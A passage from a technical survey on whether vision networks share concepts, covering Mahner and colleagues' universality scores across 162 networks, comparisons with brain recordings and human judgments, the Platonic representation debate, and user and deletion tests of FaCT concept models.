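4. They match the columns of W one-to-one between every pair of networks.

Mahner and colleagues call each column a dimension. It gives every image a weight, which might be high for pictures of food and low for everything else. A dimension serves as a concept in this survey, but it groups whole images and is not a direction in activation space.

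The similarity s of two dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists of weights. Because the weights can't be negative, even unrelated dimensions have a similarity above zero. Mahner and colleagues correct for this with a shuffled baseline that includes the matching step. If 95 per cent of the scores from 1,000 shuffles fall below a, the corrected similarity is

(s − a) / (1 − a)

with negative results set to zero. If s is 0.6 and a is 0.1, for example, the corrected similarity is 0.56. A dimension's universality is its average corrected similarity with its counterparts in the other 161 networks.

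Requiring one-to-one matches had little effect on the ranking. When each dimension was instead matched to its closest counterpart, 43 per cent of dimensions were never selected as a match, but the resulting universality scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals. Scores from a regression, which can recombine a dimension that is split in another network, also ranked the dimensions similarly (rank correlation 0.82).

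### How far the dimensions recur

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 and averaged 0.20. Most networks had both highly universal dimensions and ones that hardly recurred.

To judge how good 0.54 is, Mahner and colleagues factorised each network's similarities five times from different random starts. Dimensions from these runs had a median similarity of 0.84 after the same correction, so the most universal dimension reached about 64 per cent of that ceiling. The ceiling is high because it compares runs on the same network. Two copies trained with different seeds would probably agree less, so some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.84 may come from seeds rather than differences in design.

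The ceiling also ranged from 0.23 to nearly 1 across dimensions, so some low universality scores may only reflect an unstable factorisation. Dividing each dimension's universality by its own ceiling would help correct for this.

Universality is also an average, like stability, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show that half of the networks have the concept.

In one baseline, Mahner and colleagues replaced a network's activations with random noise, and the resulting dimensions had an average universality of 0.03. Dimensions from raw pixels also averaged 0.03, and those from untrained networks averaged 0.05. Learning therefore accounts for most of what the trained networks share.

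But when Mahner and colleagues scored the untrained networks against each other, the average was 0.22, slightly higher than among trained networks. Random filters apparently group photographs in similar ways because the photographs have regularities, such as large areas of one colour. Shuffling doesn't remove this agreement, since the agreement comes from the images and not from chance. So a score of 0.2 by itself is no evidence that networks learned the same thing. However, trained and untrained networks agree little with each other, which shows that the trained ones share different dimensions from the untrained ones.

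### What the most universal dimensions represent

Mahner and colleagues grouped similar dimensions into 1,059 clusters and chose one representative of each. Online participants saw the 64 images with the highest weights on a representative dimension, limited to one per kind of object. They decided whether the images shared an object or idea ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither. After attention checks, 432 of the 570 participants remained.

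Among the least universal dimensions, 78 per cent were labelled neither visual nor semantic. Among the most universal, only 4 per cent were, and 80 per cent were labelled semantic or both. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

| Example dimension | Label | Universality |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared food | semantic | 0.30 |
| Plants and green foliage | both | 0.29 |
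| Round, dial-like or wheel-like objects | visual | 0.15 |
| Animals, tools, food and people, with no clear theme | neither | 0.01 |

These percentages count clusters, so a food dimension that recurs in a hundred networks may count only once. The labels are also noisy. The majority labels from two random halves of the participants agreed only 57 per cent of the time. Participants who disagreed about a visual dimension most often chose "neither", so some of the supposedly meaningless dimensions may represent subtle textures. Showing one image per kind of object could also make a meaningful dimension seem meaningless. If a dimension responded only to pineapples, participants would see one pineapple and 63 images that barely activate it.

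Tests without human raters support the main result. Mahner and colleagues predicted each dimension's weights from the meanings of the object names, and separately from simple image statistics such as contrast and colour. Predictions from the names were more accurate for more universal dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62), while the accuracy of predictions from image statistics did not correlate with universality (0.00).

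They also found that in the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78 per cent of the variation in weights was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, 71 per cent was between pictures of the same kind.

The choice of images probably contributes to this result. THINGS consists of centred photographs of objects, sorted into 1,854 kinds, so the kind of object is one of the main ways its images differ. A collection of landscapes or fabric samples could lead to different conclusions about what networks share.

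Mahner and colleagues repeated the scoring on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The ranking of networks by average universality stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81, so it probably doesn't depend on tidy photographs. This doesn't show that universal dimensions would still be semantic for images that aren't of objects. Mahner and colleagues also tried to measure universality within each kind of object, but 12 pictures were too few to get scores above chance.

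The earlier study *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found a different balance in a single image classifier. The classifier's dimensions were mainly visual, whereas those behind people's similarity judgments were mainly semantic. This is compatible with the later result, because a network can have many visual dimensions even if the ones it shares with most other networks are semantic.

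The number of dimensions limits the level of detail. With 50 dimensions for the whole collection, each has to cover a broad group such as food or animals, whereas an SAE with thousands of atoms can have separate atoms for ears and paws. Mahner and colleagues obtained similar rankings of networks with 10, 30 and 100 dimensions, and less similar ones with 200. They note that their method can't recover concepts in superposition. The survey is therefore good evidence that networks share broad categories, but it provides little evidence about whether they share the finer concepts that an SAE finds.

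### Earlier layers

A classifier computes an object's label directly from the second-to-last layer, so semantic dimensions are to be expected there. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the survey at three earlier points, 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the way through each network, and had people label another 2,098 dimensions.

| Depth | Average universality | Correlation of universality with semantic content | Correlation of universality with interpretability |
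|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but the link between universality and semantic content was much weaker in early layers, so the claim that universal concepts are semantic applies to late layers. Only 3 per cent of the early dimensions were semantic, and another 14 per cent were both semantic and visual.

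Average universality falls with depth, which is consistent with the studies that match pairs of networks, where early layers were also more similar. Some of this early similarity may not come from learning, given how similar untrained networks are to each other. The survey compares layers only at the same relative depth, which can miss matches between CNNs and ViTs, so its scores for middle layers may be too low.

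### Architecture, training and size

Mahner and colleagues averaged universality over each network's 50 dimensions, then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. The values below are corrected for the number of tests.

| What differed | Networks | Estimated effect | p |
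|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained on ImageNet | 7% of the variation | 0.33 |
| Type of task | 23 ResNet-50s | 60% of the variation | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 ResNet-50s | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Training with captions, images alone or both | 9 ViTs | 38% of the variation | 0.43 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 categories | 12 in matched families | −0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

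They conclude that none of these factors alone explains universality. That is a reasonable summary if it means that universal dimensions appear in many kinds of networks, but it would be wrong to infer that the factors have no effect.

A high p-value can mean that there is no difference or that there are too few networks to detect one. For example, the training objective appears to account for 38 per cent of the variation between the nine ViTs. That would be a large effect, but with so few networks a difference of this size could easily be chance.

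The best estimate for architecture is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 29 per cent. The interval includes both zero and an effect that most researchers would consider substantial. Without the correction for several tests, the p-value would be about 0.065, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a correction is good practice when claiming that a difference exists, but it makes a real difference easier to miss. To show that architecture hardly matters, researchers would have to choose the largest effect they consider negligible and show that the whole interval lies below it.

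The comparison of averages also doesn't show whether CNNs and ViTs each share more with their own kind, since two designs can have the same average universality even if they do. Mahner and colleagues came closer to this question by recalculating each network's universality using only networks of other architectures. The new scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the old ones, so the ranking doesn't depend much on networks of the same architecture, but the correlation doesn't show how far the scores dropped. Average similarities among CNNs, among transformers and between the two groups would answer the question directly.

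The training task had the clearest effect. The 23 ResNet-50s come from Taskonomy, a project that trained the same architecture on the same images for different tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images ranked last.

Training images seem to matter too, at least when they cover a narrow range of subjects. Even the Taskonomy networks for recognising objects and scenes had an average universality of only about 0.12, compared with a typical value of 0.22 for the whole survey. This may be because all the Taskonomy images show the insides of buildings. Among four other networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects just over 0.1.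 The face dataset was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a lack of images can't explain its low score.

Mahner and colleagues also compared seven CLIP networks trained on different collections of web images. These varied less in universality than seven networks picked at random (p = 0.009). The researchers take this as a sign that training data matters little. But the seven also shared an architecture and training objective, so their similarity could equally mean that one of those matters a lot.

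Average universality had almost no correlation with a network's number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.04 over 101 networks). Larger or more accurate networks therefore did not tend to have more in common with the other networks.

### How much differs with the seed alone

Any effect of architecture has to be judged against the variation between networks of the same design. Chen and Bonner (2025) provide such a comparison in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, using 20 ResNet-18s that differed only in their initial weights, 19 networks with different architectures trained on ImageNet, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks.

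Their dimensions are principal components, the perpendicular directions that PCA finds in each layer. For each component, they fitted a regression that predicts its activity from all the sampled layers of another network. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual activity over all the other networks. This score is more lenient than that of Mahner and colleagues because a component counts as shared even if it is spread over many neurons and several layers of the other network.

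Even so, most of the more than 200,000 components had universality scores near 0, and a small number scored near 1. The pattern was much the same in all three groups. Most components were specific to one network even when only the seed differed, but a few recurred across architectures.

This suggests that much of what looks specific to an architecture may be specific to a single training run. Architecture may still have an additional effect, but the scores of the two groups aren't directly comparable because the ResNet-18s were trained on a smaller set of images than the networks of different designs. Training 20 ResNet-50s and 20 ViTs on the same images would make it possible to separate variation between architectures from variation between training runs.

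### Brains and human judgments

If very different networks develop the same dimensions, the cause may lie in the visual world, and brains might have developed them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen the same THINGS images. This late stage of the visual system is important for recognising objects. For each network, they used regression to predict the activity at 298 recording sites from the network's 50 dimensions.

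Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other half.

The test with people used about 4.6 million judgments in which participants saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A network's choice was the object left after pairing the two most similar. Networks with higher average universality tended to match people's choices more often, with a correlation of 0.76. Networks agreed with people 42 per cent of the time when using only the more universal half of the dimensions, and 37 per cent when using the other half. Chance agreement was 33 per cent.

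Universal dimensions may be linked to brain recordings and human judgments because all three reflect kinds of object. When Mahner and colleagues controlled for how strongly each network's dimensions followed object kinds, the correlation with the macaque recordings stayed at 0.76, and the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.58. Object kinds therefore explain part of the link with human judgments but not the link with the recordings.

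The mix of networks may also inflate both correlations. The survey includes 25 Taskonomy networks, which have low universality and probably predict brains poorly because they learned tasks such as removing noise. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much of each correlation they account for.

Among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well a network predicted the macaque recordings (0.06), but it correlated with accuracy on the human judgments (0.67). Some of the link with human judgments may therefore come from the images and the networks' basic design rather than from training.

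The best evidence for a causal link comes from nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average rose from 0.20 to 0.26. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the same networks were measured before and after the training. However, the networks were trained to imitate another network that had been adjusted to human judgments, so they may also have picked up some of that network's other dimensions.

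Chen and Bonner found a similar link in people, using brain scans of eight participants viewing photographs of natural scenes. In each group of trained networks, a component's universality had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 with how well the scans predicted its activity. Keeping only a network's most universal components, fewer than ten of them, hardly changed its overall similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also had components in common, but these resembled brain activity much less.

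### Are universal concepts more important?

The evidence conflicts on whether concepts that recur across networks matter more within each one. In the survey of 162 networks, universality and importance had a rank correlation of 0.01. Thasarathan and colleagues, who trained one SAE jointly on three networks, reported a correlation of 0.63, which rose to 0.89 for concepts that were often active in all three networks at once. They concluded that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

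The two studies measure importance differently. Mahner and colleagues remove a dimension from W, rebuild the similarity matrix from the rest, and record how much less of its variance the result explains. A dimension is important if the network's similarities between images can't be reproduced without it. Thasarathan and colleagues use a quantity called energy:

energy of concept k = ‖(average activity of k) × Dₖ‖²

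Here Dₖ is the concept's direction in the dictionary, and the average is over all patches, including those where the concept is inactive. In this comparison, they measure universality as the number of patches on which the concept fires in all three networks.

Both quantities are higher for concepts that fire more often. Suppose concept A fires on 10 per cent of patches in every network and concept B on 1 per cent. Both have an activity of 1 when they fire and a direction of length 1, and 30 per cent of each concept's firings coincide in all three networks. A and B are equally consistent across the networks, but A scores higher on both measures.

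| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings common to all networks | 30% | 30% |
| Patches where it fires in all networks | 3% | 0.3% |
| Energy | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A dictionary of such concepts would show a strong correlation between energy and the number of joint firings, even though none is more universal than another. This may also explain why the correlation rises to 0.89 for concepts with at least 1,000 joint firings. The cut-off removes concepts that fire often in only one network, and among the rest, frequency may account for most of the variation in both energy and joint firings.

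Frequency probably doesn't explain everything, because the concepts with the highest energy also tended to have a larger share of joint firings, and this share doesn't automatically grow in proportion to frequency. But training a universal SAE favours concepts that reduce the error in all the networks, which itself links sharing to importance. A better test would correlate energy with the share of joint firings among concepts that fire about equally often.

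The near-zero correlation in the larger survey is also limited, because it covers only 50 broad dimensions per network. Chen and Bonner kept all the principal components, including thousands that explain very little variance. They expected the most universal components to be those with high variance. When they controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain fell from 0.61 to 0.29 in the ResNet-18s, which implies that rank is related to both universality and similarity to the brain. All three results could be right if importance separates the main concepts from a long tail of minor ones that rarely recur, but doesn't predict which of the main concepts are universal.

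Neither measure shows whether a network's predictions depend on a concept. A background concept could have high energy and a large effect on the similarity matrix but hardly change which class the network predicts.

### The dispute over convergence

These surveys bear on a wider argument about whether neural networks are becoming more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and expected it to apply across architectures and even between image and text networks.

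Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' similarities over all pairs of images at once. Its chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to images, which reached 8 in these comparisons, so wide networks score as similar even if they have nothing in common. The other main measure counts how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Its chance level is only 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the networks' width.

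Correcting by shuffling lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one they call Aristotelian, which says that networks converge on which images are close to each other but not on how far apart they are. For instance, two networks could both have a wolf as the nearest neighbour of a husky, but one could place them much farther apart than the other.

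The correlation of 0.45 that remains after correction is moderate, so the corrected results weaken the case for global convergence but don't refute it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that CKA and shared neighbours differ in two ways, so contrasting their results can't show which difference matters. CKA is global and compares the sizes of similarities, while the shared-neighbours measure is local and compares only which images are neighbours.

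In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such criteria in a lattice ordered from weak to strong. They place the Platonic claim at the top and shared neighbours, the main evidence for that claim, near the bottom. On this account, the two hypotheses differ partly because they require different degrees of agreement.

The 162-model survey lies between these extremes. With the values of σ that Mahner and colleagues usually chose, two images at a typical distance have a similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.14, so the dimensions mostly reflect images that are closer than average. But each dimension covers a much larger group than ten neighbours. Agreement on such groups was moderate in the survey, which fits the Aristotelian hypothesis better than the Platonic one. The results also don't support the idea that larger or more accurate vision networks have more in common.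 This doesn't directly contradict the trend for shared neighbours, because Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models and ranked them by the language model's ability.

Some evidence suggests that architecture limits convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict how a simulated scene will change, each built on an existing image network. Those built on ViTs became more alike during training, but the one built on a ResNet remained different from them. The study included only one ResNet and five simulated tasks, so the effect of architecture needs more testing before the result can be generalized.

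*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that networks that behave alike must also be alike inside. The study used very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour, so every neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull.

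The evolved network and the trained one produced matching pictures of a skull, but their neurons were very different. The evolved network built the skull from a few orderly parts, while the trained one had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation, in which information about one thing is split among disconnected pieces, and changing one piece also changes unrelated parts of the picture.

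These are toy networks produced by two very different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that two image classifiers trained by gradient descent will differ as much. But it does reveal a gap in the surveys, whose networks all learned by gradient descent, apart from the untrained baselines. Some of the dimensions these networks share could therefore come from that method and not from the visual world. If large networks are also fractured, a concept might be present in all of them and still score low because it is split differently in each.

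*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. It cites the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and sometimes to cows in the dark, the correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents "horse" or "horse or dark cow". The same doubt applies to the survey's food dimension, because many of the dishes in its top images were on white plates or in bowls, according to a language model's description. Testing the networks on pictures of food without plates, and of plates without food, would help to show whether they respond to the same thing.

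## Tests with users and by removing concepts

A diverse or recurring set of concepts makes a better explanation only if people understand it more easily or if it more accurately reflects what the network does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation of a vision model to be interpretable by people, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. This section focuses on FaCT, a model by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, because they tested it both with users and by removing concepts.

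### How FaCT's contributions add up

Most extraction methods leave the network unchanged and estimate afterwards how much each concept matters. FaCT instead makes the concepts part of the network. It starts from a network built of B-cos layers, which have no added constants. For a list of weights w of length 1 and an input x, such a layer computes

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

Here cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between w and x, and B is a setting above 1. For any one image, the second factor is a constant, so the layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single matrix, so each class score is a weighted sum of the activations at any earlier layer.

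FaCT inserts a TopK SAE, also without constants, after one of the layers. The rest of the network receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect the prediction. Because the reconstruction is a sum of concepts, the score is too:

score of class c = Σₖ contribution of concept k to class c

The division leaves no remainder. The same method can also divide a concept's activity among the pixels of the image or the concepts of an earlier layer. In one example, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus", and an early curve concept contributed 2.9 per cent of the activity of a later wheel concept.

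A concept's contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose B is 2, a class has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains 3 units of one concept and 4 of another, in perpendicular directions. The weighted sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and the cosine is 1, so the score is 5. Without the second concept, the weighted sum falls to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the score is 1.08. The second concept contributed 3.2, but removing it lowers the score by 3.92, because the matrix depends on which concepts are present.

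The sums are also exact only for FaCT. They describe the network with the SAE inside it, which differs slightly from the original B-cos network and more from an ordinary ResNet or ViT.

### One method in three architectures

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT models from a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small ViT, placing the SAE at several depths in each. The models lost less than 3 per cent in ImageNet accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without an SAE. The method needed more concepts in early layers to reach the same accuracy. The researchers had to allow 64 active concepts per position in block 4 of the ViT's 10 blocks, whereas 32 or fewer were enough in the later blocks.

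These results show that FaCT is portable, but not that the same concepts recur. Each layer of each network has its own SAE, and nobody matched concepts between them. For instance, the DenseNet has a concept for tiles in an early layer, and the ViT has one for bathroom tiles in a late layer. These two concepts might be active on the same images, or one might respond to any grid of lines and the other to shiny bathroom walls.

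Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report seeing many concepts repeated across architectures at similar depths, but they measured repetition only within a layer. SAEs of the same size but with different numbers of active concepts had an average stability of 0.76 in the DenseNet's second block and 0.70 in its fourth.

### The consistency score

A faithful explanation may still consist of concepts that make no sense to anyone. FaCT's designers check for this with the consistency score described earlier, which they call the C²-score. If E(I) is the average of DINOv2's features over the pixels responsible for the concept in image I, and S(I) is the share of the concept's total activity that falls on that image, then

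consistency = Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)), over all pairs of different images I and J

C² = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of random regions

In the last block of the ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's single channels (its neurons). In the third block of the DenseNet, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. On a dataset of bird species, the concepts in the last block of a smaller ResNet scored 0.58 and the channels 0.32, and FaCT reduced that network's accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

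The random baseline matters most when comparing shared concepts with class-specific ones, such as those from CRAFT. DINOv2 tends to produce somewhat similar embeddings for regions from pictures of the same class, so the baseline is 0.40 within a class but only 0.0005 across ImageNet. A raw consistency of 0.45 would therefore be a good score for a shared concept but barely better than random for a class-specific one.

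However, subtracting the baseline may overcorrect, because a shared concept can still score almost 1, while a class-specific one can't score above about 0.60. Suppose a class-specific concept has a raw consistency of 0.75 and a shared one has 0.45. After subtraction they score 0.35 and 0.45, so the shared concept ranks higher. Dividing the class-specific score by its maximum of 0.60 gives 0.58 and reverses the order. Mahner and colleagues rescaled their universality scores this way.

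FaCT's advantage over CRAFT on this measure is thus less certain than its advantage over single channels, where both sets of concepts are shared and have the same baseline. CRAFT's concepts also came from a different network, a standard ResNet-50 rather than the B-cos version used for FaCT.

### DINOv2 as the judge

Thasarathan and colleagues found that DINOv2 has some concepts of its own, so the C²-score may favour concepts that resemble DINOv2's over equally good ones that don't.

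To answer this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable and consistent concepts from the DenseNet were. For each volunteer, they compared the ranking of the late-layer concepts by rating with the ranking by consistency. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

This is good evidence that the score reflects more than DINOv2's peculiarities, at least for late layers. The evidence is weaker for individual concepts, because each volunteer rated only about 20 late-layer FaCT concepts, and with only a moderate correlation, the score may differ from people's ratings on many concepts. Early layers have no such comparison, and DINOv2 might be less suited to scoring their concepts, such as curves and colours. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 can be used to evaluate different kinds of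 concept.

### What the volunteers rated

The same 38 people provided the main evidence that FaCT's concepts are interpretable. The study used 100 early and 100 late randomly chosen concepts, plus 30 channels from each depth for comparison. Volunteers saw the ten images that most activated a concept and rated it from 1 to 5. Some saw only the images, while others also saw which pixels were responsible. No one saw both versions of the same concept.

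In both early and late layers, the volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the channels. Showing the pixels responsible for each concept raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points and one for backgrounds gained 3. These gains are plausible because it is hard to guess from ten whole photographs that the network is responding to a curve.

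The size of this benefit is uncertain. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four rated each version of a concept. The published comparison also covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the pixels. Some of those will have scored low by chance, and a second group would tend to rate them higher even if the pixels didn't help.

Another weakness of ratings is that people can feel they understand a concept when they don't. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly, with 377 participants and SAE concepts from six ViTs. Participants saw a concept's top images, with maps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second task, other participants described the concept in words and said how confident they were.

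Participants were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, yet DINOv2 scored lowest on both clicking and agreement between descriptions. This is another reason to be cautious about using DINOv2 as a judge, although the C²-score uses DINOv2's full features rather than its SAE concepts.

The best predictor of a network's score was how concentrated its concepts were in the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. A dictionary with a wide range of spatial sizes may therefore describe a network more completely but be harder to understand, because large, diffuse concepts give people fewer specific parts of the image to identify.

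### Deleting concepts

Ratings can't show whether a network relies on a concept, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted FaCT's concepts from each image one after another, starting with the most important, and recorded how fast the class score and accuracy fell. Deleting the concepts that a good measure of importance ranks highest should cause a steep fall. They used 400 images from 50 classes and compared FaCT's contributions with two measures from earlier work: saliency, which uses gradients, and Sobol indices, which involve switching off many random sets of concepts.

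FaCT's contributions produced the steepest falls, especially in early layers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Sobol indices, because they take a lot of computation to estimate when there are thousands of concepts. CRAFT normally estimates them from 32 sets of samples, but this comparison used only four, because even four required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

In the early layers, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active on every image and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activation, which the SAE needs for every reconstruction because it has no constant terms. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but FaCT's contributions still did better than the other two measures.

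A concept can recur across runs and be important to the model without being a useful explanation. For example, a concept that is always active would probably recur in almost any run, and deleting it does great damage, but it barely helps a user understand why the model classified a particular image as a school bus.

Deletion tests in general are also hard to interpret. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that a drop after deletion reflects both the importance of what was deleted and the effect of giving the model an input unlike any it has seen. Removing the average activation is an extreme example, since it moves every activation away from its normal range. As a control, that paper deletes the same number of items at random, which shows how much damage deletion does by itself.

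### A basketball image classed as volleyball

Sharing one dictionary among all classes is useful for examining mistakes. One DenseNet model classified a picture of a basketball game as volleyball. A map of the important pixels didn't explain why, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues broke down the scores for both classes by concept.

Four of the top concepts contributed to both the volleyball and basketball classes: balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs. The jersey concept's top images include players of both sports. One other top concept contributed only to volleyball, and another only to basketball.

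CRAFT was less helpful for the same picture. It found understandable concepts for each class, including what looks like a floor in both, but its output doesn't link the two floor concepts. A user would have to match them by their activity, as in comparisons between networks.

The shared concepts explain why the scores were close but not why volleyball won. For that, one can subtract the contributions concept by concept, which works because they add up exactly. The numbers below are invented:

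| Concept | Basketball | Volleyball | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Jersey | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Volleyball only | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Basketball only | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |

In this example, the ball makes the largest contribution to both scores but hardly affects the choice between them. The published analysis gives each contribution as a share of the positive total for its own class, so one class's figures can't be subtracted from the other's. The researchers also didn't delete the volleyball concept to see whether the prediction changed to basketball, which would have directly tested their account.

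The names of these concepts are less certain than their contributions. An automatic method matched the first two to the common English words "balls" and "jerseys", but it matched people in sports shirts to "rugby" and limbs to "flexible". Someone who saw only the names might think the network had confused three sports.

### Do recurring concepts explain better?

Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE with a new seed on each of their six networks. They counted a concept as recurring if its best match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.5, then recalculated the clicking scores for recurring concepts only.

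| Network | Recurring concepts | Score, all concepts | Score, recurring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 80% | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 65% | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| CLIP | 50% | 0.797 | 0.764 |
| DINOv3 | 51% | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| SigLIP | 77% | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 0.710 | 0.698 |

Restricting the test to recurring concepts changed the scores little. DINOv2 had the largest share of recurring concepts and the lowest score. In most of these networks, the majority of concepts recur, so the full and restricted tests cover mostly the same concepts. Comparing recurring with non-recurring concepts would be more sensitive. But in CLIP, where only half the concepts recurred, dropping the others lowered the score, so people must have understood some of the dropped concepts well.

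By contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that features shared between seeds in language models were easier to explain, and Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions shared by many vision networks were easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues may have found no such link partly because they tested only concepts that were important for a prediction, which probably excluded much of the noise. Their lenient cut-off of 0.5 may also have contributed.

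Whether a recurring concept does the same thing is a separate matter. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this by removing a concept from a ViT's activations, separately removing its match from another seed's SAE, and comparing the two changes in the network's output:

error = Σ ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first change.

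| Network and layer | Concepts in each SAE | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

The third row comes from a preliminary experiment used to help design the test. In the other three settings, none of the 4,608 pairs made by shuffling the matches among trained concepts passed, so passing is good evidence of a real correspondence. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder directions had cosines above 0.7. Two concepts can have similar directions but be active on different patches or by different amounts.

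A check that needs less computation takes this into account by comparing what the two concepts add to each patch at the SAE's layer. It predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. It can still miss a failure. One pair passed this check but failed the full test twice, the second time on a new set of images.

The study also tried to use outlines of labelled objects to check whether matched concepts keep their names, but more than nine in ten concepts fit no label well enough to get a name. In the few pairs where both concepts had names, the names nearly always agreed, even when the pair failed the test. In SigLIP, all 12 named pairs that failed shared a name. The numbers are small, but they show that two concepts with the same name can affect a network differently.

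### Do diverse concepts explain better?

The usual measures of diversity do little to predict how well people will understand a dictionary. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared such measures with an automatic interpretability score for 27 combinations of SAE type, network and dataset. For this score, one model describes each part of an image in words. A language model then reads the descriptions for a concept's top images, guesses what the concept is, and uses that guess to predict the concept's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

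Neither coherence nor connectivity correlated strongly with this score. The SAEs with the highest scores, between 0.28 and 0.43, had coherences of 0.84 to 0.99, so each contained at least one pair of similar atoms. Plain SAEs had much lower coherences, between 0.21 and 0.31, but scored only 0.15 to 0.35. The automatic score needs more validation, however. In a small survey covering only two concepts, it had a correlation of 0.62 with people's performance (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

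A larger dictionary may make finer distinctions, but it may also make each concept less dependable as a unit of explanation. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE concepts from CLIP and DINOv2 to human annotations, then altered one attribute in an image to see whether the matching concepts responded as expected. Increasing the dictionary size could make them respond less reliably. In the removal tests on DINOv2, the share of passing pairs in layer 11 also fell, from 70 per cent with 3,072 concepts to 41 per cent with 6,144.

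### Do concept explanations help people decide?

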